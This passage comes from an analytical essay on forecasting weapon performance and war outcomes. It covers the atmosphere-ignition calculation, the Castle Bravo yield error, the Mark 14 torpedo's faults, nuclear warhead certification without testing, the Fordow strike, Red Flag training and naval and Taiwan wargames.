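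Above about 100 billion degrees, energy losses were less than three times gains, an uncomfortably small margin. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and another effect would have drained energy from the electrons as the fire spread. The physicists also checked whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans could feed a reaction. They conceded that a more complex way of burning might exist, and asked for more work because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental evidence.

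Nuclear tests since then have not ignited the air. That is weaker support for the method than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a failure. But calculations at the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1979 supported the physics, ruling out a self-sustaining explosion in the atmosphere or the oceans. To ignite, the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they have, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

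The prediction in LA-602 used observations from other settings. Physicists had studied the electric forces between nuclei and the radiation of fast electrons in many experiments, and they had good reason to expect both to behave the same way in a fireball. A more capable analyst can learn a lot from this kind of inference, since it may find consequences of existing theory that others have missed.

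### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, produced a yield of 15 megatons. The device's designers had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo the Largest U.S. Nuclear Explosion*.

The usual explanation for Bravo is that its designers left a reaction out of their model. They knew that lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium in the fuel, would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator, therefore uses Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling. It adds that the same mistake made a later shot, Castle Romeo, three times as powerful as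 predicted.

Physicists knew very little about lithium-7. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first papers on how it reacts with fast neutrons. The paper's estimate for tritium production was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Thomas (1954), in *Determination of the 14-Mev Li7(n,n'a)T Cross Section*, had put the cross section, a measure of how readily the reaction happens, at 325 millibarns, give or take 75. The modern value is 302. He also found almost no sign of the reaction that *The Black Hole Case* describes, in which lithium-7 gives off two neutrons and turns into lithium-6.

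But lithium-7 probably does not explain Bravo's yield. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that it contributed only a little to the yield in modern calculations at Los Alamos. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme heat and pressure, and say that the real cause may never be fully understood. Their evidence also comes from models, though the results from the two laboratories agree.

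A better analyst might have found the lithium-7 reaction before the test. Thomas worked mostly from existing measurements, and Bates and Chadwick think physicists knew enough by 1954 to have expected the reaction. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, adding it to the model would not have corrected the prediction by much, and researchers have still not identified the main mistake after seventy more years of work.

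The Bravo designers also had a harder task than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who had to show only that the air would not burn. The three physicists could assume the most dangerous value for an unknown quantity and check that losses still exceeded gains. That method gives a limit, but the designers needed a best estimate. They had to calculate for conditions that no laboratory could reproduce, using crude treatments of some reactions, whereas the argument about the atmosphere rested mainly on well-tested physics. Either group could have missed a process. A wide safety margin can absorb a small omission, but a best estimate has no such margin. Even a wide margin gives no protection against a process that works in an entirely different way.

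The designers of Castle Bravo did much better when asked for a maximum yield than for an expected one. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a message of 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos gave the expected yield and a much higher maximum for safety planning. The actual yield of 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons. The book is an official history co-written by a Los Alamos scientist, so it may be biased in the laboratory's favor, but the message dates from before the test.

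Those precautions did not protect the islanders. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 people to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened at the predicted yield too, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. In 1952 the planners had moved people off the nearest inhabited atoll before Ivy Mike, an even more novel test. It yielded 10.4 megatons against an expected 10 and produced surprisingly little measured fallout. They decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls before Bravo, partly to save money and partly because they treated that one result as enough to predict how fallout from such bombs behaves.

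In early 1954, weapons designers had very few thermonuclear tests to check their calculations against. Weapons laboratories have since learned to certify warheads without exploding them, but they can check their computer programs against data from decades of real explosions.

### Opponents who adapt

The calculation for Bravo was wrong, but the device did not change its behaviour in response to it, as an opponent might. If a government learns how deep a bomb can reach, it can build its next plant deeper, and the bomb's record against earlier plants will then be a poor guide to its effect on the new one.

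The optimist and the skeptic cannot allow for this, because their update rule assumes a fixed reliability. Suppose they have seen 80 successes in 100 firings when the enemy finds a countermeasure that cuts the reliability to 20%. Of the next 20 firings, 4 succeed. The optimist's estimate falls only to 72% and the skeptic's to 65%. Their estimates are closer together than before, but both are more than 40 points too high. With a longer record, they would adjust even more slowly. They could give old results less weight, but how much less depends on how quickly the enemy adapts, which they also do not know.

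An opponent can also respond to the forecast itself. Suppose a defender has one anti-aircraft battery and two sites to protect, north and south. An attack succeeds if the battery is at the other site. The attacker's model, based on past deployments, gives an 80% chance that the battery is in the north, so the attacker plans to strike the south. If the defender guesses this, it moves the battery south and the attack fails. A better model of past deployments would not help, because the defender has a reason to break whatever pattern the model finds.

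The outlook is more hopeful for opponents who meet repeatedly. According to Miller and Sanchirico, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer concluded in 1993 from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about how the rest of it will go. Like the theorem, this result requires that the players have not ruled out what actually happens. It also requires a long game, and a government planning the first use of a weapon may get only one move.

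Game theory can also help in a single encounter by guaranteeing a player a minimum chance of success. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose between north and south, the attack has an even chance of success wherever the battery is, even if the defender knows about the coin. An attacker who accepts those odds does not need to predict what the defender will do.

Like the argument about the atmosphere, the guarantee covers the worst case among the possibilities on the list. It fails if the defender has an option that the attacker doesn't know about, such as a second battery or a way to protect both sites at once. A defender may search for such options, a problem that bomb designers don't face with the rock above their target.

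## Testing weapons in peacetime

Engineers on a test range control almost everything. They choose the target and the weather, and they often replace the warhead with instruments so they can recover the weapon and fire it again. In combat the warhead is live, the crew may be under fire, and the people on the target are trying to escape. A good result on the range is evidence about combat only if these differences don't matter much. Engineers usually have to judge that themselves, and the US Navy misjudged it with its Mark 14 torpedo.

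### Three faults in one torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo in American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and nobody had fired one in combat. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, describes extensive trials at the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. But a torpedo cost $10,000 to $15,000, according to a recollection on the website Destroyer History, and the navy wanted its torpedoes back. Crews fitted them with exercise heads full of liquid, which the torpedoes expelled at the end of their run so they would float. Crews also set practice shots to pass under the target ship. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the American navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, while the Japanese navy did so extensively.

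The Mark 14 torpedo carried a secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, that could set off the warhead in two ways. When the torpedo passed under a ship, the exploder was supposed to detect the change in the magnetic field and detonate the warhead beneath the unarmoured bottom of the hull. If the torpedo hit the ship's side, the impact released a firing pin.

In 1926, Newport tested the magnetic part of the exploder with live warheads against an old submarine. The Bureau's history says that the first shot sank it, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which ran under the hull without exploding. The navy did not repeat the experiment before the war. Even if it had fired two shots and both had worked, it could have been 95% confident only that the exploder worked at least 22% of the time.

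The first problem discovered was that the torpedoes ran about ten feet deeper than their crews had set them. This was partly because the Bureau had made the warhead heavier, so the exercise head no longer matched it. The torpedo also measured its depth from water pressure, and its designers had put the sensor where it gave a false reading. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that was also badly placed and had the same error, so the two instruments agreed.

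Newport also checked its torpedoes by firing them through nets and looking for the holes. But nets sag and drift in a current, and when the holes didn't match the recorder's reading, the station trusted the recorder. In 1938, half the torpedoes fired by destroyers in exercises off California failed. Many surfaced with mud on their heads, a sign that they had hit the bottom in 90 feet of water. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

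By June 1942, American submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little success. That spring, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had warned that the torpedoes ran four feet too deep, which it apparently blamed on the light exercise heads, according to Weapons and Warfare. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the south-west Pacific, had a submarine fire at a fishing net hung in an Australian bay. The holes were 11 to 15 feet too deep, according to a second article from the Naval Submarine League. The Bureau disputed the result, so Lockwood repeated the test. On 1 August the Bureau announced that its own tests had found the torpedoes running ten feet too deep.

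Crews could now allow for the depth error, and more torpedoes reached their targets, but many exploded too early. The depth problem had hidden this fault because a torpedo running far below a ship was often too deep for its magnetic exploder to work. At the right depth, the torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field some way from the hull and could explode as much as 50 feet short, which looked like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2%.

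Newport had done most of its tests in one magnetic latitude, although the Earth's field varies from place to place. Secrecy made things worse, because until the summer of 1941 the fleet's torpedoes carried a dummy exploder and the fleet did not know that the real one existed. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early and only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood, by then in charge of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, collected reports of premature explosions from his captains and from decoded Japanese radio messages. On 24 June, at his request, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the fleet to switch off the magnetic feature.

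Every torpedo then depended on its firing pin to set off the warhead. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker with its first two salvoes and kept firing at the stationary ship. It fired 15 torpedoes in all and claimed 12 hits, but no torpedo exploded after the first two salvoes.

Lockwood's staff fired two torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii, and one failed to explode. They then dropped ten dummy warheads, fitted with real exploders, 90 feet onto a steel plate. The warheads hit at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's top speed of 46, and seven of the ten exploders failed. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, the sudden stop jammed the pin against its guides. A square hit was therefore more likely to fail than a glancing one. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger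 spring, but the spring was too weak once the navy made its torpedoes faster.

The submarine *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes on 30 September 1943, almost 22 months after the Japanese attack. The south-west Pacific command kept using the magnetic exploder until March 1944, by which time the Mark 14 torpedo was reliable.

Submariners came to suspect their torpedoes in combat, but they could not easily tell what was wrong. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters, so the Bureau had some reason to blame the captains. A report in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 firings. Tests with a net and ten dropped warheads settled questions that hundreds of shots at enemy ships had left open.

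The navy could have run the net and warhead drop tests in 1938. The Mark 14 torpedo is therefore good evidence that organisations miss facts they could have found, but weak evidence that some facts come to light only in war. Rear Admiral William Blandy, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, said much the same in 1943, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until engineers had tested it in conditions as close as possible to those of battle.

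Some of the conditions a weapon meets in war depend on the enemy. The Japanese may have known enough about the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder to counter it by altering the magnetism of their ships, although the evidence is inconclusive. They also had the Type 93, a torpedo with a much longer range than any other. The US naval attaché in Tokyo learned of it in 1940, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed his report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than America's. Type 93s later sank American ships whose crews thought they were out of range. Better trials of the Mark 14 would not have warned those crews, but the Bureau could have taken the attaché's report more seriously.

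### Certifying a warhead without exploding it

American weapons designers cannot follow Blandy's rule for nuclear warheads, because the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. The main substitute for these tests, according to the congressional auditor GAO, is a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, sets out the method on behalf of Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the warheads.

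Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, use a petrol engine to explain a gate, which is an all-or-nothing step. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn. Once the spark is strong enough, the fuel releases about the same energy even if the spark is stronger. A thermonuclear weapon has a gate between its two stages, because the first stage (the primary) must explode powerfully enough to ignite the second (the secondary).

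Let *V* be the best estimate of the primary's yield at the low end of its range, and *T* the best estimate of the yield that the secondary needs. The margin is

*M* = *V* − *T*.

Both estimates could be wrong. If *V* might be too high by *U*<sub>1</sub> and *T* too low by *U*<sub>2</sub>, the total uncertainty is

*U* = *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose the primary yields 9 units, give or take 1, and the secondary needs 5, give or take 1. Then the margin *M* is 4, the combined uncertainty *U* is 2, and *M*/*U* is 2.

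*U* is only an estimate of the largest possible error, and the true error may be larger, so a ratio above 1 does not guarantee success. The table gives the chance that the error exceeds the margin under two error distributions. In the first column, the errors follow a normal distribution and *U* is one standard deviation. In the second, they follow a Lorentzian distribution, which makes very large errors much more common, and *U* is half the curve's width at half its maximum height.

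| *M*/*U* | Normal | Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |

A ratio of 3 is therefore excellent or alarming, depending on the distribution. Eardley and colleagues note that there are too few data on the nuclear components to determine the distribution, so designers estimate it from simulations and their own judgement. This is why the laboratories ask for a ratio well above 1.

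Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* calls it "sound and valuable" but says that the laboratories had not identified every gate and still relied on expert judgement. A senior manager at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, told the council that quantifying uncertainty was a goal not yet achieved.

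According to the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the weapons laboratories mostly tested how sensitive their computer programs were to the inputs, and so could miss errors in the structure of the models. Only a comparison with experiments can measure those errors, and a good match with old experiments does not show how accurate a program will be for a new experiment. The reviewers thought that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs they had already exploded. They urged the laboratories to find a way to measure how close a new design is to those earlier ones.

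The chapter also distinguishes two situations in which a warhead has a 90% chance of working. In the first, loose manufacturing makes one warhead in ten fail, so sending two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the second, all the warheads are alike, and there is a 10% chance that the designers have misunderstood the physics and none will work, so sending two leaves the chance at 90%. *Tinosa*'s captain was closer to the second situation, because every torpedo he fired had the same badly designed pin.

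### Live warheads and the call to resume testing

A warhead also has to work after a missile has launched it, shaken it and brought it back through the atmosphere. Countries have rarely tested that whole sequence. In the 1962 Frigate Bird test, an American submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. A treaty signed the following year banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Since then the United States has flown missiles with dummy warheads and tested the parts of real warheads separately. Separate tests can work well, but the Mark 14 torpedo's firing pin also passed its tests until engineers changed another part of the torpedo.

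In October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, which it does constantly without exploding them. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile tests. Statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up.

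The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that full American tests would lead other countries to test as well, helping them catch up. This is plausible on statistical grounds, since a country with few past tests learns more from a new result than a country with many.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosive underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, says the purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, describes a large cavity about 300 metres down, which weakens the seismic waves and makes an explosion harder to detect. It adds that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled"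 Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that US officials allege China secretly tests nuclear weapons in such cavities.

If the allegation is true, such tests would give China the kind of private information that can lead to war in the bargaining model. Better detection would reveal that a test had taken place, but probably not what the testers had learned.

### What the strike on Fordow showed

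The GBU-57 had been through years of modelling and testing before June 2025, but Iran had built the target it was used against. Among the first figures after the strike, *How the US bombarded Iranian nuclear sites while avoiding detection* (Amiri and Kinnard, 2025) reported that the Americans had dropped 420,000 pounds of explosives. That figure is the full weight of fourteen bombs, including their steel casings, and does not show how deep the bombs went.

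Other official estimates were more modest than the Pentagon news service's claim of destruction. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at months. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. The delay depends on how well the bombs worked, but also on how much equipment and uranium Iran had elsewhere and how hard it tried to rebuild. Neither a short delay nor an unusable plant would show whether all the bombs worked as designed.

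After dropping GBU-57 bombs on Iran, the United States ordered more. InternetUA's *Ось такий він, «Пенетратор» для аятол* (2026), relaying a report from The Defense Post, describes a contract worth more than $100 million to replace the bombs used. As of June 2026, it had found no reports that the United States had used the GBU-57 in its air campaign against Iran earlier that year. The order suggests that the air force still valued the bomb, but it would probably have restocked even after a partial success, since it had nothing else as powerful for such targets.

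Meanwhile, Iran was rapidly expanding another underground complex, south of Tehran, and the United States was hurrying to develop a bomb that could destroy it, reports The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Racing To Develop Massive New Bunker-Buster*, citing satellite images published by CNN. *Bunker Busters* (Park, 2026) describes a wider pattern of America's adversaries hardening and burying their sites in response to its precision weapons. By late 2026 it was known that the bombers had reached Iran and dropped fourteen bombs on two sites, but the public evidence did not establish how well each bomb had worked inside the rock.

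### Learning from one battle

In May 2025, Pakistan flew Chinese-made J-10C fighters armed with PL-15 missiles against India, the first known combat use of either. Pakistan said that it had shot down several Indian aircraft, including French-built Rafales. India later acknowledged losing aircraft but rejected Pakistan's count. Many analysts changed their estimates of the Chinese weapons after the fighting, which was better evidence than any exercise that they could work against a modern air force. But it did not show how often they would work. Even an agreed count of losses would depend on the radars, the pilots and the orders that each side's crews had to follow, as well as on the missile.

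Peacetime tests answer a narrow question better than combat does if engineers can reproduce the conditions that matter. They can repeat a firing and change one thing at a time, and 59 straight successes demonstrate 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A single success in combat gives the same confidence only that the weapon works at least 5% of the time. It still counts for more than a single success on the range because combat also tests the conditions that the range left out, but only as they were that day, against an enemy who had not yet seen the weapon.

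In 1942 the US Navy twice drew the wrong lesson from a single battle. At the Coral Sea in May, its slow Devastator bombers torpedoed the Japanese carrier *Shoho* without losing a plane. Commanders took this as evidence that the aircraft and its torpedo worked well enough together. The plan was for dive bombers to arrive slightly earlier and draw off the enemy's fighters, but at Midway a month later the torpedo bombers arrived first. The Japanese shot down nearly all of them and took no torpedo hits. The navy then put more dive bombers and fewer torpedo bombers on its carriers. By mid-1944 it had better aircraft and had largely fixed the torpedo, but Cox thinks the shortage of torpedo bombers helps explain why American aircraft sank so few ships at the Battle of the Philippine Sea that June.

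## Wargames and exercises as substitutes for combat experience

The American and Japanese navies both wargamed the Pacific war before they fought it. A wargame has human players on opposing sides but no real forces. The players' decisions change the situation, and the new situation affects what they decide next. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts roughly this definition, which excludes computer simulations that run without players.

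In a typical game, two teams plan their moves, often knowing only what their own scouts could have seen. Umpires or a rulebook, sometimes with dice, then determine who found whom and what each attack destroyed. The teams learn some of the results and move again. Afterwards, analysts trace how the decisions and rulings led to the outcome.

A wargame's designers decide in advance how often a missile hits, how many aircraft can fly and sometimes whether troops will keep fighting. As with simulated firings, a game cannot test the numbers its designers put in. The players supply options, misunderstandings and reactions that the designers did not write into the game. In one game about a domestic disaster, officials from a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless they formally requested it. Rubel treats this as solid knowledge, because the federal rules were the same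 outside the game.

Most results are less certain. Rubel, who headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a class in which a small fleet destroyed a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row. Each roll had a one in five chance of a hit, so the chance of five hits was about three in ten thousand. Analysts could replay the fight a thousand times to see how unusual that was, but most wargames are played only once. Umpires who don't follow fixed rules sometimes choose a result that the organisers need and work backwards to it. They may sink a ship only to see how the staff handles the report, so analysts who count sunken ships across several games will learn little about the ship.

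Players also take more risks than real commanders, since nobody dies and the results have no consequences once the game ends. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them exposed.

### What the Newport games foresaw

Between the world wars, students at the Naval War College in Newport repeatedly played wargames against Japan. Chester Nimitz, who studied there in the early 1920s and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, said in a 1960 lecture that the students had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook* adds that he made one exception, the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war.

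Admiral Chester Nimitz overstated how well the Newport war games had anticipated the Pacific war. The faults in the Mark 14 torpedo surprised his own submariners, and the range of Japan's Type 93 torpedo surprised the crews it hit. The games were unlikely to reveal either. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, their rules contained the latest assessments of American and enemy capabilities. If the navy was wrong about a torpedo, the rules could include the same error.

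Gaming a war in many different ways also makes it likely that at least one game will resemble the real war. This is useful preparation, but a forecast would have required identifying that game beforehand.

The games did better on a question of supply. Through the 1920s and 1930s, they repeatedly indicated that a fleet on its way to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands. Supporters of a direct dash from Hawaii nevertheless prevailed in the navy until the mid-1930s, according to the history that Rubel cites. Officers already knew the distances and roughly how much a fleet consumed, so a good analyst could have reached the same conclusion without a game, but the games helped officers see what followed from those facts.

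The Hoover essay calls the popular story of the Newport games a myth and credits the games mainly with training a generation of officers. Many students first considered how aircraft and submarines would affect a naval campaign while playing them. Nimitz may have been right that the games prepared him well, even though they did not predict the war.

### The game before Midway

The Japanese navy rehearsed the Midway operation from 1 to 4 May 1942 aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and the dice gave them nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about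 the next operation. In the actual battle a month after the rehearsal, American aircraft sank both ships and the other two carriers in the force.

The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a stronger version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did and an umpire ruled it impossible.

The museum's curator and Rubel both defend Ugaki's ruling on the hits. The bombers in the game were land-based and attacked from high altitude. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway attacked the same way and missed with every bomb, while dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. Ugaki had good reason to think the dice had produced a freak result, and correcting it made the game more realistic.

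The story also depends on one witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and co-wrote a book about the battle in 1951. He claimed that the Japanese carriers had strike aircraft on deck, minutes from take-off, when the dive bombers arrived at about 10:20. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) explains how the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully refuted him. Japanese flight records show that the carriers were launching and recovering fighters until about 10:10, which left no time to bring the strike aircraft up from the hangars. Fuchida was unreliable on other matters too, but Parshall and Tully share his low opinion of the game, which they call "four days of scripted silliness".

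A more serious criticism concerns how the planners responded when someone asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese while they were attacking Midway. Rubel thinks the planners ignored the question because it threatened a plan based on surprise, and notes that they did not even add searches in the direction from which the Americans came. Naval Wargames' *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's blog post, disputes this, saying that because of the game the carrier commander was ordered to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships. If that is right, the planners took a precaution but did little to find out whether they needed it.

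The question was more useful than the dice rolls, because the staff already knew that high-level bombers rarely hit moving ships but had not planned properly for an ambush. The same navy had been more willing to learn from its games a few months earlier. According to the naval affairs website CIMSEC, its planners changed parts of the Pearl Harbor attack because of them.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

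*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a more systematically designed modern series of wargames about a Chinese landing on Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran the games, and the players included retired officers, officials and think tank experts. The American and Chinese sides had separate maps of the Pacific, and a map in another room covered the ground fighting on the island (Military Times, *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*).

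CSIS ran its wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times with different scenarios. In most of them, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. China also lost heavily. Running the game many times shows whether a result depends on one clever move or one lucky roll.

The defence also depends on Taiwan's own army. Vermilion China's newsletter *CSIS Wargame Analysis* lists four conditions that CSIS identified for defeating an invasion. The first is that Taiwan's forces must be willing to fight. They have to slow the Chinese advance long enough for the Americans to destroy the landing fleet and any ports and airports that China has captured.

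Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion fails in 90% of games in which Taiwan's army holds out and in 20% of games in which it collapses. If the army has a 95% chance of holding out, the invasion fails 86.5% of the time, and if the chance is 50%, it fails 55% of the time. More games would give better estimates of the 90% and the 20%, but the chance that the army holds out must be estimated from other evidence, and nobody has observed how Taiwan's present army behaves under invasion.

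American intervention is also mostly an assumption. When Military Times reported on the series, CSIS counted 22 runs at the time, and the United States was heavily involved in all but one. The high rate of Chinese defeat therefore does not account for the chance that an American president stays out.

The Washington Times (2023) reported that China is often said to win the US military's own games. Because the results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether these games assume weaker defences than other games, start from a harder scenario or serve a different purpose. The two sets of results may not conflict.

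CSIS has also run 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. At its *Report Launch* event, the team described how a blockade might begin, with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding and seizing merchant ships. CSIS's *Lights Out?* concluded from the games that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain and could lead to a large war. This finding depends more than the invasion results do on how people react to each other, which is what players can contribute. But players also tend to take too many risks, because they don't face the consequences of sinking a Chinese ship, and that tendency matters most here.

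### Ten missions without the losses

Live exercises use real aircraft and crews, so organisers have to assume less about what people can do. The best-known example is Red Flag, which the US Air Force began at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 1975. The base's *40 Years of Red Flag at Nellis* traces it to disappointment over Vietnam, where American pilots shot down only about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost. A veteran of the first Red Flag staff put the ratio in Korea at ten to one. *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikam and Frick, 1970) gives lower air force figures of 900 claimed victories for 139 losses, or about 6.5 to one.

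The Red Baron reports, which studied the Vietnam fighting, helped persuade Major Richard Suter that inexperience was killing crews in their first ten combat missions. According to Eielson Air Force Base's *RF-A provides realistic, effective combat training*, pilots who completed those missions unharmed were much less likely to be shot down later. Suter's solution was to let crews fly their first ten missions in an exercise.

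Practice missions can substitute for combat experience only if experienced pilots survive because they have learned something. Loss rates would also fall from one fight to the next if the worst pilots died first. For example, if nobody improves, and half of all new pilots have a 2% chance of dying in each decisive fight while the other half have a 60% chance, the loss rate will be 31% in the first fight, about 10% in the third among those still alive, under 4% in the fifth and 2% in the tenth. Ten practice missions would not save anyone in this example.

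Herbert Weiss, an American analyst, found a curve of this shape in records of fighter pilots from both world wars. By about the tenth fight in which somebody was shot down, a pilot's risk had dropped to around 2%. Weiss thought selection was the more likely cause, because the drop was too steep for pilots to have learned so much in so few fights. Millikam and Frick judged the evidence inconclusive and suspected that both effects were at work. They proposed controlled experiments in which nobody would be killed. Weiss also counted only fights in which somebody was shot down, which are far rarer than missions, so his curve does not directly support the number ten.

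Training provides better evidence of learning, because the weakest pilots are not killed between measurements. *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, cites a review of 241 practice bombing runs by navy pilots. After 14 hours of flying at a special school, the pilots' average miss distance had fallen by a factor of 3.3. Within 45 days of leaving, they were no more accurate than when they had arrived. Pilots can therefore learn a combat skill without combat, but they may lose it before they need it.

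The board argues that the navy's Top Gun school and later Red Flag showed the same for air combat. It credits Top Gun with a dramatic improvement over Vietnam but admits that much of its evidence is anecdotal. The commander of the unit that runs Red Flag told Nellis Air Force Base that past participants often describe their first combat as hard, "but not as hard as Red Flag". They may be right, but this evidence comes only from pilots who survived their first combat.

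Red Flag suited the problem the air force had in 1975. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* notes that few crews had any experience of the enemy's smaller, more agile fighters before meeting them, and that crews who were shot down rarely saw their attacker. The air force already knew a good deal about those fighters. According to Leading Edge Airpower's *Red Flag, Realistic Training, and the U.S. Air Force's Way of War* (2015), special American squadrons, the Aggressors, had access to Soviet equipment and imitated Soviet tactics until the aircraft closed to a turning dogfight. Such an exercise passes on experience that somebody already has, so the Aggressors can only guess how to imitate a weapon that no American pilot has met.

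### What a second player adds

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in a 1987 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), why a game might produce ideas that analysis cannot. Games hold people's attention and let them try policies they would not want to propose seriously, but ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same results. However rigorous or imaginative a person's analysis is, though, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

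In a wargame, a second player can often name a few enemy moves that the planner overlooked. Suppose an enemy has 100 possible moves and the planner overlooks 20. If the second player also overlooks 20, independently of the planner, the two together will miss only about four. A single planner who is twice as thorough will miss ten. The second player helps much less if he has the same training and overlooks the same moves, as might happen when copies of one language model play both sides.

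In a two-sided wargame, the opposing player wants to win, so he looks for moves that would wreck the plan, while the planner may prefer not to find them. The Naval War College in Newport built its games around this. *Trends in Modern War Gaming* credits William McCarty Little, who joined the faculty in 1887, with developing two-sided games there. A speaker at a Hoover Institution event said the games were meant to teach students to out-think an enemy. He contrasted them with the Japanese games before Midway, in which officers carried out their own plan and then asked what could go wrong.

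The students who played Japan at Newport were American naval officers, and by Nimitz's account none of them had thought of the kamikazes. They had different orders from their opponents but much the same education, so their thinking was only partly independent of their opponents'.

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games to political scientists who study events that are rare or hard to observe, which would include cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. It stresses ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people really make such decisions. Researchers can design new games or use the records of old ones, and the paper treats both chiefly as ways to study how people decide. That is a more modest use than predicting who will win, and the evidence from Newport and Midway supports it. The resemblance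 to real decisions is still incomplete, since no game reproduces the strain of sending people to their deaths.

A second player can suggest a move without anyone knowing whether it would work. If a student at Newport had proposed crashing aircraft into ships, the umpires would have had to decide how many would get through, with no battle to base the number on.

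## Forecasts of wars of a new kind, from 1914 to 2022

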